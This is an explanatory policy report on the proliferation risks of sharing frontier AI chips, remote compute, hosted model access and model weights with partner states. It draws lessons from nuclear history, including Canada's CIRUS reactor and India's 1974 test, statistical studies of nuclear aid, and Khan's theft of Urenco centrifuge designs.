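# Shared access to frontier AI compute and model weights, and the risk of proliferation

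## What is shared, and what counts as proliferation

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier models, the AI models at or near the best general capability of their time. Other governments and firms want that capability. Its owners can share it by placing chips in a partner's country, renting out time on chips elsewhere, letting the partner query a model that stays on the owner's machines, handing over a copy of the model, or training a new one with the partner. Each of these is useful to the partner, but may also give the partner, or someone who steals from it, the means to do serious harm. Governments and experts disagree about whether such sharing spreads dangerous capability or removes the partner's reason to build its own. Governments have argued over the same question about nuclear technology since the 1950s, and the nuclear record is the longest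 available for comparison.

By the mid-2020s US export rules stopped companies based in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but those companies could apparently rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted this practice. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau says it fears that such customers could train models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or the theft of algorithms. The same document rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January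 2025, which the government had never enforced. This also removed an export control on model weights, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Weights, training compute and hosted access

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The American research institute RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes the weights as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". Anyone with the file and enough chips can run and modify the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

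Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common estimate for a model with N weights and D training tokens is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Running a trained model takes only about 2 × N operations per token, where N is the number of weights (or of active weights, in designs that use part of the network for each token). With 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, training takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and producing a million tokens takes about one 45-millionth of that. Someone who receives the weights can therefore run the model without the compute needed to train it.

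With hosted access, the model runs on its owner's machines. The user sends requests and gets back answers but never receives the model's weights, and the owner can log the requests or end the service.

Chips are easier to withhold than weights. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that sellers can exclude buyers from hardware because it is a physical good with a very concentrated supply chain, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to pass on and are not used up when someone else uses them.

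### Five arrangements, by what the partner ends up holding

A partner country's government has physical power over any chips on its territory, whoever owns them. The best-known case is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). But the chips' location does not determine who uses them. The anchor tenant of a proposed 1.44-gigawatt site in Queensland, Australia, would be Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic's Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents*.

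A customer who rents remote compute uses chips in someone else's data centre and takes delivery of no equipment. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that the service fell outside export controls for this reason, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But the customer keeps whatever it makes there, including the weights of any model it trains, which it can download and take elsewhere.

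The November rule therefore limits how much capacity such a customer may rent without a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100-equivalents, or the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s perform roughly 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so they would take nearly four years to train the 400-billion-weight model described above. A customer could train a capable model within the limit, but would have very little room to train one at the frontier.

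With hosted access, the partner receives only the model's outputs. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes giving NATO's communications agency access to the company's cybersecurity models, with use of up to 300 billion tokens a month. It also describes similar access for the EU's cyber agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. A model's owner, or the owner's government, can end such access within a day, as happened to foreign users of two Claude models after an American order in June 2026.

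By contrast, a partner with a copy of the weights can run the model where nobody else sees the requests, retrain it, and keep it after the agreement lapses. Giving one government the weights is still much more limited than releasing an open-weight model, which anyone may download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control once they publish weights. Someone who receives the weights privately can promise not to pass them on, but the owner has no reliable way to recall them.

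What a partner receives varies more in joint training projects than in any other arrangement. Depending on the founding agreement, the partner may get a share of the machines, a copy of the trained model, a place on the engineering team, or only a right to use the product. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) outlines one version, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" in which governments and companies would together develop or distribute advanced systems.

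Real deals mix these forms. If an American company runs its own model in a data centre in the Gulf, local customers have hosted access, but the host state could gain physical access to the chips and a working copy of the weights.

### Four routes out

Capability can leave an arrangement through misuse, when a user with permitted access does something the supplier forbids. In late 2025, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The British defence institute RUSI cites this case in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Misuse also includes distillation, in which a user trains another model on the original model's answers to reproduce the original's abilities.

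Model weights are the obvious target for theft. A RAND study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack them and defines five levels of protection, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. In *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker explained that level 1 holds off amateurs, level 3 copes with crime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant for weights that are a priority target for a state's hackers. The speaker added that some developers still keep weights on researchers' laptops. Giving a new partner a copy creates another place to steal the weights from, and the partner's security may be worse than the developer's.

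A host government can openly seize chips on its territory by sending in troops or passing a law. Governments routinely use the same authority over their territory in milder ways. In November 2026 the government of Queensland barred the regional council from deciding on the Anthropic site for 60 working days while it studied water and power supply, as Exame reported in *Por que esse estado na Austrália disse não para um data center* (2026). A state that seized a site could gain chips for its own use, if it could maintain them and the supplier had no way to disable them. It might also get weights, if it reached them before the owner erased them.

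People take know-how with them when they change jobs. An engineer who has helped to train a frontier model knows which methods failed, which can save a later employer months of work and much compute. Suppliers try to prevent this with a black-box arrangement, in which the partner uses or hosts equipment without learning how it works. A joint project is hard to run that way because much of its purpose is to work together.

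| Arrangement | What the partner holds | Misuse of permitted access | Theft | Seizure by the host | Know-how carried off by staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips on its soil | Physical power over machines | Sale of time to a barred customer; forbidden training | Smuggled chips; weights copied on site | Full exposure | How to run large clusters |
| Rented remote compute | Machine time, and any model it trains | Training a dangerous model | Little that renting makes easier | Only by the country where the chips stand | Practice in training |
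| Hosted access | Answers | Attacks made with the model; distillation | Break-in at the owner's servers, a risk with or without sharing | None, unless the servers stand in the partner's country | Skill in use |
| Copy of the weights | The model | Removal of safeguards; unwatched use | Each copy is a new target | The partner already has the file | Close study of the model |
| Joint training project | Whatever the agreement grants | A member turns the model to ends the others reject | More sites and staff to attack | By the state that houses the machines | The training methods themselves |

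### The capabilities at stake

Most of what a frontier model can do is harmless, so concern about proliferation centres on cyberattack and on biological and chemical weapons. The 2026 evidence on cyberattack is substantial, though much of it comes from interested parties. Organisations in Anthropic's restricted pilot of its Mythos model reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), but Anthropic gave no breakdown by severity. A review by ENISA and its sister agency CERT-EU, which OpenAI cites, is smaller but easier to judge. Software maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them as genuine. Ho and colleagues were already pointing in 2023 to systems that could reinvent dangerous chemicals and solve basic problems in synthetic biology.

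A tool that finds flaws can help defenders patch them or attackers exploit them, so whether a transfer is aid or proliferation depends on who ends up using the tool. It also matters whether the recipient can keep what it receives. A hacker who abuses a hosted model loses the dangerous capability when the model's owner closes the account, whereas a state that has the weights keeps it permanently. People call both outcomes proliferation and often conflate them in arguments about AI. RUSI adds that the surrounding software and the operator's skill matter a great deal in a cyber operation, so an unskilled owner can do less with a model than possession of it suggests.

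### Nuclear terms and the bargain of 1968

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors need, or the roughly 90 per cent needed for weapons. By convention, uranium below 20 per cent is low-enriched (LEU) and uranium at or above 20 per cent is highly enriched (HEU). The same kind of centrifuge can produce both, and enriching uranium for a power reactor takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

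The other path to a bomb uses plutonium, which forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. To get the plutonium, a state must separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one explosive device.

Specialists say a state has nuclear latency when it has the means to build a bomb, such as a working enrichment plant, but hasn't built one. Its breakout time is how long it would take to get a bomb after deciding to break the rules. Similarly, a government with a large computing cluster on its territory but no dangerous AI model has latency, and its breakout time depends on how fast its engineers could train or obtain one.

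The IAEA's safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material in time for other states to react. Inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements and install seals and cameras, but they cannot physically prevent a government from taking the material.

These inspections support the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, members agree to share it as fully as possible, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The bargain makes sense only if a state can receive a good deal of peaceful technology without coming much closer to a bomb,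 or if receiving it weakens the state's motive to build one enough to offset the added capability.

### Three views of what sharing does

On one view, sharing gives recipients the means to proliferate. A weapons programme needs equipment, material and trained people, and peaceful assistance provides some of each. The recipient may sincerely intend only peaceful use when it signs, but governments change, and the equipment and engineers remain. The November chip rule rests on similar reasoning. Even Ho and colleagues, who are sympathetic to wider access, grant that the dual-use nature of general-purpose AI could prevent their proposed Collaborative from distributing its systems widely.

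The rival view is that sharing removes the motive. Building a frontier model or an enrichment plant is slow and expensive, and a partner with dependable access to someone else's has little reason to try. Dependence also gives the supplier leverage, since it can threaten to stop. Ho and colleagues suggest, calling the idea speculative, that access could draw states into a common system of rules. RUSI makes the argument in reverse: the June 2026 order encouraged governments to seek models of their own or to lean on open-weight ones, though RUSI doubts that this will bring them real independence. The UAE's ambassador to Washington put the partner's side in May 2026, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026): "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." (He was expecting further shipments of chips, and would have had reason to say so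 in any case.)

A third view holds that capability spreads regardless of what the leaders share. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, which many actors could afford without any help from the leaders. Open-weight models shorten the wait further. RUSI reports that some now come close to frontier systems on cyber benchmarks, although closed models are still the most skilled at exploiting flaws. The usual reply is that delay is valuable because it gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses a model would attack.

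The supply and motive views can both be true. The same deal can give a partner the means and remove its motive, and the danger then depends on how likely the motive is to return and how much the partner could do alone if it did. Historical cases help, but suppliers do not choose partners at random. They tend to share with states they already trust, which makes sharing look safer than it is. They also sometimes share with states they suspect of wanting a weapon, to persuade them not to build one, which makes sharing look more dangerous than it is. Simply counting the recipients that later built bombs would include both biases.

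## India's research reactor and the record of civilian nuclear aid

People who argue that peaceful nuclear aid spreads the bomb usually start with India. In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid programme for Asia. Under the agreement, as summarised in Nonproarchive's *CIRUS Reactor*, Canada would pay for the design, the manufacture and the supervision of the installation, train Indian staff, and send experts for the first period of operation, while India would supply the site, labour and local materials and use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The reactor cost about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million, according to *Exporting Disaster*, published by the anti-nuclear campaign site DiaNuke. The United States supplied the heavy water, and the reactor became known as CIRUS.

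Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen instead of the ordinary kind. It slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium, without an enrichment plant. If the operators take the fuel rods out early, the plutonium in them is of the grade weapon designers prefer. Such a reactor makes a little under a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. CIRUS had a thermal power of 40 megawatts, so it would have made between 8 and 9 kilograms if it ran for two-thirds of the year, or about enough for one bomb.

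CIRUS started up in July 1960. In 1964 India opened a reprocessing plant beside it at Trombay, near Mumbai, according to a history reposted on RallyPoint. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion under the desert at Pokhran, using plutonium from CIRUS, as Deccan Herald confirmed in its report on the reactor's final shutdown. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) described India as still the only country to have exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful use.

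India's government does not seem to have wanted a bomb yet when Canada helped it. The RallyPoint history cites Joseph Cirincione, a non-proliferation specialist, who saw little evidence of Indian interest in a weapon during the 1950s. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its own bomb in 1964. By then India had the reactor, the trained staff and the reprocessing plant.

### What India had promised

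India's promises to Canada and the United States left open whether a nuclear explosion could count as peaceful. The idea was less odd in the 1960s, when American engineers were testing nuclear blasts as a way to dig canals and harbours. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also provides for its members to share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. But an explosive that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city, and a state that builds one for digging learns most of what it needs to know to make a weapon.

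The suppliers saw the problem years before the test. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describe Canada as "unsettled" in 1968 by the discovery that India might be developing a nuclear device. India insisted that it was free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives, but American officials thought this was "tantamount" to developing a weapons capability. In 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not regard an explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use, and India rejected that interpretation. Both sides therefore knew about the disagreement for four years before the test, but neither contract had a procedure for resolving it.

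The suppliers also could not easily check what India was doing. The IAEA opened only in 1957, and Dawn points out that its safeguards did not exist when Canada sold the reactor. Canada's own agreement with India had minimal safeguards. In 1972 Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board thought that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and explain the loss as scrap.

The Carnegie Endowment (2006) says that India "cheated" and that it now admits having tested a weapon design. That admission makes the charge hard to dispute, though in 1974 India could at least argue that it had not broken its promise, which was badly drafted.

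Canada and the United States each supplied half of the first fuel load for CIRUS, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but India later made fuel rods from its own uranium. Heavy water lasts for years and needs only small top-ups. India could therefore run the reactor without regular deliveries, and its suppliers had no fuel shipments to withhold when they began to worry.

### The suppliers respond

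Canada ended all nuclear cooperation with India after the test. By then it had handed over designs for its CANDU power reactor, which also runs on natural uranium and heavy water, and India based many of its later reactors on them. The cut-off hampered India's power programme. In 1986 most Indian reactors still needed heavy water, and the country had trouble getting enough of it. But Canada could not recover the plutonium or the know-how, and CIRUS ran until 2010.

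In 1975 seven governments that exported nuclear equipment, including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the group published guidelines under which each exporter should obtain IAEA safeguards on what it sells and a formal assurance that the buyer will not use it for any nuclear explosive. The assurance closed the gap that India had used. The group also urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The guidelines are not legally binding, so each member applies them through its national export law.

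These rules still allowed a buyer to run an inspected reactor beside an uninspected one. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of the buyer's nuclear facilities, and the group did the same in 1992, according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017). In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from this condition, even though India's nuclear test had prompted the group's formation. The exemption gave India access to the market again and let it keep its weapons. India permanently closed CIRUS as part of its deal with Washington.

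### Does civilian aid usually end this way?

India is one of more than a hundred countries that have received civilian nuclear aid. To test whether it is typical, political scientists have built tables in which each row covers one country in one year (a "country-year"). They record the nuclear help the country had received and check whether it went on to seek or build a bomb.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) makes the broadest claim, that civilian nuclear aid in general raises the risk of proliferation, using more than 2,000 bilateral cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. A government that already has reactors and trained physicists can expect a weapons programme to be cheaper and quicker, so a security threat may lead it to start one when it would not have started from nothing. Statistical models supported this argument. Countries with more agreements were more likely to begin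 a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. The effect held even when the aid consisted of training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann concludes that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) examines only "sensitive assistance", which he defines as help with designing or building a weapon, deliveries of a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The definition excludes reactors, scientific exchanges and fuel services. He finds twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000, from China in 1958 (with Soviet help) to Libya and North Korea in 1997 (with Pakistani help).

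His method, the Cox proportional-hazards model, treats a country's yearly risk of acquiring the bomb as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

Here h₀ is a baseline risk shared by all countries, and each x is a characteristic of the country, such as its income or whether it has a lasting rival. If x₁ is 1 for countries that have received sensitive assistance and 0 for the rest, assistance multiplies the risk by exp(b₁). Using data on 5,901 country-years from 156 countries, Kroenig estimates b₁ at 2.09, which means assistance makes the risk about eight times as high. Among the 18 countries that already had a weapons programme, the multiplier is a little over four. When he compared recipients with non-recipients that had similar wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, the multiplier was about thirteen.

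The history of Israel's programme makes such large numbers believable. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967. Similarly, China kept technicians in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they were helping with was fully working. Pakistan had also stolen centrifuge designs from Europe. A state that has to learn these things by itself can lose years. Iraq tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 before it settled on one.

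The IAEA also gives help through its Technical Cooperation programme, which Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, call the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. Much of that programme deals with medicine, farming and water. But Miller reports their finding that states were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons if they received technical aid on the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to reprocessing spent fuel. The IAEA, which also inspects nuclear programmes, may therefore have made a few dangerous ones easier to carry out.

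Miller tested whether electricity programmes lead to weapons. He counted a country as having a nuclear energy programme if it had a power reactor running or under construction, and he excluded research reactors. His main data set covers about 6,200 country-years from 1954 to 2000. In a given year, countries with an energy programme had a 0.51 per cent chance of starting to pursue weapons, against 0.20 per cent for the others. But countries with power reactors are also richer and more industrial. After he controlled for that, the odds were only 1.4 times as high, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Industrial capacity by itself multiplied the odds by more than seven. In seven of his nine models, the estimated effect of an energy programme was negative.

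He also asked whether an energy programme helps a state that has already decided to seek a bomb. Since 1954, nine such states have had an energy programme, and four of them succeeded: France, India, Pakistan and South Africa. Three of the eight states without one also succeeded. The comparison depends on how North Korea is classified, since it had power reactors under construction only briefly. These figures count it as having no energy programme. If it is counted as having one, the success rates become 50 per cent with a programme and about 29 per cent without.

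### Different meanings of "assistance"

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which are also five of the seven states that Miller records as having pursued weapons with no energy programme. These five states therefore support the link in Fuhrmann's data and weaken it in Miller's. Both choices are defensible, because a signed agreement may bring training and equipment even if no power station follows, or it may bring nothing.

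CIRUS shows how much the definitions matter:

| Study | What counts as help | Result | Treatment of CIRUS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuhrmann | Any civilian cooperation agreement | More pursuit and more acquisition | Within the definition |
| Kroenig | Weapon designs, weapons-grade material, enrichment and reprocessing plants | Risk of acquisition about eight times as high | Outside it; India is not a recipient |
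| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical cooperation | More proliferation after fuel-cycle aid | Outside it; the aid came from governments |
| Miller | Power reactors, running or under construction | No clear effect | Outside it, though India counts because of its power reactors |

Kroenig's data therefore classify India as a state that built a bomb without sensitive help. The yes-or-no variable also does not record how much help a country received. Kroenig writes that suppliers repeatedly turned Egypt away, and he presents Egypt as a state that failed to build a bomb for lack of foreign help. Yet his list of recipients includes Egypt, for French help with reprocessing in 1980, and the model gives that help the same weight as the help Israel received at Dimona.

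The two 2009 studies contradict each other on reactors. Kroenig reports in a footnote that countries that had ever received foreign help in building a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and that the difference was statistically significant in some versions of the model. He suggests that the 1968 bargain may be working, with states giving up the weapons option in return for reactors. The dispute continued in the journal *International Security* with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), in which Kroenig, Christoph Bluth, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor responded to Fuhrmann's article and Fuhrmann replied.

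Miller's article comes closest to a later replication. He borrows control variables from Fuhrmann, tries two other lists of which states sought weapons, and repeats the analysis for the years after 1968, with much the same results. But he does not rerun the count of agreements, and he accepts that cooperation agreements and IAEA aid may raise the risk even though power programmes do not. He attributes this difference to power programmes attracting more foreign attention and their owners having more to lose.

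### Few bombs, and recipients chosen for a reason

All of this rests on about fifteen decisions to pursue a weapon in 47 years, a count worked out from Miller's percentages. About four came from countries with a power reactor running or under construction, and only Argentina had one running at the time. Scholars doubt that Argentina ever wanted a bomb. Iran is also among the four, although work on its only power reactor had stopped when it began its weapons programme. Without Iran, the near-significant link in Miller's simplest model disappears. Miller admits that his tests have limited power, so they cannot rule out a moderate effect.

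Kroenig's result is no more robust. Nine countries acquired the bomb in his period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. His finding remains statistically significant if he drops any one of the three, but not if he drops any two. Even with all three, the standard error implies that the true multiplier could be anywhere from about 2 to 28. Miller cites a count of more than thirty significant predictors of proliferation that researchers have proposed. Since so few countries have acquired the bomb, some of those correlations are surely due to chance.

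Selection is harder to deal with, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help. Sweden set up its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapon. In such a case, the ambition for a weapon leads to both the aid and the weapons work. Miller tries to limit the problem by measuring energy programmes a year before the outcome, and Kroenig by looking separately at states with weapons programmes. But a government may hide its intentions for much longer than a year.

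Suppliers also choose whom to help. The Soviet Union gave China enrichment and reprocessing equipment partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland and wanted to strengthen China's defences. Some of the eightfold increase in risk must reflect donors who were content to see the recipient armed. Strategic interests shape ordinary civilian deals too, and *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found very little support for the claim that concern about proliferation determines who gets them. Countries that share an enemy with a supplier attract more aid, and that enemy also gives them a reason to want a bomb.

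The bias could also be in the opposite direction if suppliers deny power reactors to the states they most distrust. Miller looked for such refusals and found one that worked, against Libya, which already had a weapons programme by then.

### Being watched, and having something to lose

Miller grants that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier. He thinks two political effects roughly cancel this out.

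First, power reactors attract spies and inspectors. The owner has to buy parts and fuel from foreign firms, and the reactors' locations are widely known. Miller compared sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of assessments of countries with a nuclear energy programme and in 52 per cent of the others. But assessments were accurate about as often for both groups (37 and 33 per cent, by subtraction), because analysts tended to overestimate the weapons programmes of countries with power reactors. This tendency may still discourage a government from cheating, but it also produces false alarms. The sample includes only assessments that the American government chose to release.

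Iraq shows the danger of focusing on foreign reactors and missing other routes to a weapon. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and thought that a future one would depend on a large foreign-supplied reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq was pursuing uranium enrichment instead, and by 1991 it was probably a few years from a crude weapon.

Second, a country that relies on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries ran nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. The United States also imposed sanctions more often on states with power reactors, doing so in 29 per cent of the years in which they were seeking weapons, compared with 9 per cent for states without power reactors. Taiwan faced such pressure in 1977 over its secret weapons work. Most officials at one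 meeting that year said that Taiwan had to accept the American demands, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and Washington controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its own programme in the same period, after the United States threatened its nuclear supplies and Canada said it would help with reactors only if Seoul did not build a reprocessing plant.

Both governments also depended on American military protection, so their reliance on supplied fuel does not fully explain the outcome. The threat to cut off fuel works only if the supplier is willing to carry it out. Washington imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other interests took priority.

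Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues that civil cooperation can hamper a developing country's ability to build a weapon, citing Yugoslavia. Cooperation may well have this effect in some states, but it plainly did not in India.

### Which kinds of help matter

The case is strongest against sharing enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and weapon designs, even though the statistics are based on three countries. These transfers help with making the explosive material, which is the hardest part of building a bomb. The evidence suggests that power reactors running on imported fuel under inspection add little or no risk, as long as suppliers are prepared to stop deliveries. But many countries with such reactors keep the option of building a bomb. Twenty-one states have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and fifteen of them had energy programmes.

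It remains disputed whether supplying training or research reactors such as CIRUS contributes to proliferation. The terms of supply may matter as much as the reactor itself. In 1969 Canada agreed to sell Taiwan a research reactor of nearly the same design as CIRUS, and Taiwan also planned to use the reactor's plutonium for a weapon. But IAEA inspectors had access to the reactor, and Taiwan needed American fuel and protection. Taiwan shut the reactor down in 1988 without having built a bomb.

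## Urenco and the theft of its centrifuge designs

Kroenig's study ranks help with building an enrichment plant among the most dangerous kinds of nuclear assistance. Yet on 4 March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed at Almelo to pool their work on enriching uranium with centrifuges. Their joint company, Urenco, is now one of the world's main enrichment suppliers, and none of the three governments has used it to make a bomb. But in the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, gained access to Urenco's centrifuge designs. He then ran Pakistan's enrichment programme and later confessed to selling nuclear technology to three other states.

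### The Treaty of Almelo

A gas centrifuge is a thin cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall and leave the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. One machine does very little enrichment, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in a "cascade". The physics was publicly known by 1970, but it was difficult to build a rotor that could spin for years without breaking, so the valuable knowledge concerned alloys, bearings, welds and manufacturing methods.

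Enrichment had until then been mainly an American and Soviet monopoly, according to Laka's *URENCO 1970‒2020* (2020), a brochure from a Dutch anti-nuclear archive. The three governments expected nuclear power to grow rapidly and wanted a European source of fuel. The treaty text, in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), also mentions the progress each country had already made with centrifuges and the hope that joint industry would help integrate Europe.

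Each government, or a company it nominated, could take an equal share in the joint firms. The three governments promised to use the centrifuge commercially only through these firms. A government that wanted to start new commercial research had to offer it to the firms first, and could go ahead alone only if they had not accepted within four months.

Each member therefore gained a claim on the other two countries' research. Britain already had nuclear weapons and an older kind of enrichment plant at Capenhurst. West Germany and the Netherlands, which had neither, became part-owners of an industrial enrichment technology.

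The partners planned an initial capacity of 350 tonnes of separative work a year, or 350,000 separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort needed to enrich uranium. A large power reactor needs a little over 100,000 SWU a year, so this would have fuelled about three. Making 25 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 5,000 SWU. A plant of the planned size could therefore have produced material for some 70 bombs a year if its cascades were rearranged.

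A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the collaboration, and its decisions must be unanimous. It decides on security rules, safeguards and the sites of major plants, and the joint firms have to carry out its directives. It also decides on any proposal to send information, licences or equipment outside the three countries, so any one government can block an export. A member may leave after ten years, on a year's notice, but remains bound by its promises on weapons, safeguards and secrecy.

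Those promises include not helping any state without nuclear weapons to get them, and two of the three partners were such states. The joint firms may not produce weapons-grade uranium for weapons. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, and from the IAEA check this mainly by accounting for nuclear material. This accounting can't detect the copying of a drawing, because no material goes missing. Copying a file of model weights also leaves the original in place. Protecting the designs depended on security at each site, which was a national responsibility. Norman Lamont, then a junior energy minister, told the British Parliament that the partners had agreed minimum standards but left each country to apply them, according to Hansard (1979).

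### What Khan could see

Khan had studied metallurgy at Delft in the Netherlands and taken a doctorate in Belgium. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory owned by the Dutch group VMF-Stork. FDO did research for Ultra Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in the project, so Khan never worked for Urenco directly.

In October 1979, the Dutch interior minister told the lower house's intelligence committee that the Ministry of Economic Affairs had classed Khan's post as one of low confidentiality. He said the security service, then called the BVD, had therefore made only a simple administrative check and found nothing against Khan. He added that Khan's studies of metals had not brought him into contact with vital information about the project. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979) records this account.

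A working group of officials from several ministries had already reached a very different conclusion in secret. Its July 1979 report, which the Dutch radio programme VPRO Argos quotes in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005), found that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO.

Khan gained much of this access through translation work. In the autumn of 1974 he spent two weeks translating at the Almelo enrichment plant. FDO also needed reports on how to manufacture certain centrifuge parts translated into English. Khan volunteered his wife to translate them and took the reports home, although some were classified as confidential. A list of his assignments, attached to the working group's report, shows that from 1975 this translation work covered the 4-M, then the most modern Dutch centrifuge. He also did research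 on metals for the 4-M, on its drive, and on welded joints in a cascade's connecting pipes.

These records show what Khan handled, but not which pages he copied or when he decided to pass them on. His most likely motive was India's nuclear test of May 1974. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper and Mian, 2007), a report for Dutch campaigners against the arms trade, repeats a claim that Khan wrote twice that year to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services.

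### The warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, said that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. In *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021), a later review of Veerman's treatment, Dutch officials accept that he made two anonymous calls in 1975 to a director's secretary at FDO's parent company to report suspicions about a foreign colleague. They could not establish whether he named Khan.

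In October 1975 Khan's behaviour at a nuclear trade fair in Basel added to earlier suspicions, according to Slijper and Mian, and FDO moved him to another position. In a second inquiry that year, the BVD confirmed that he had shown a special interest in parts of the centrifuge project but did not find that he had obtained vital information. At the end of the year he went to Pakistan on leave and never came back.

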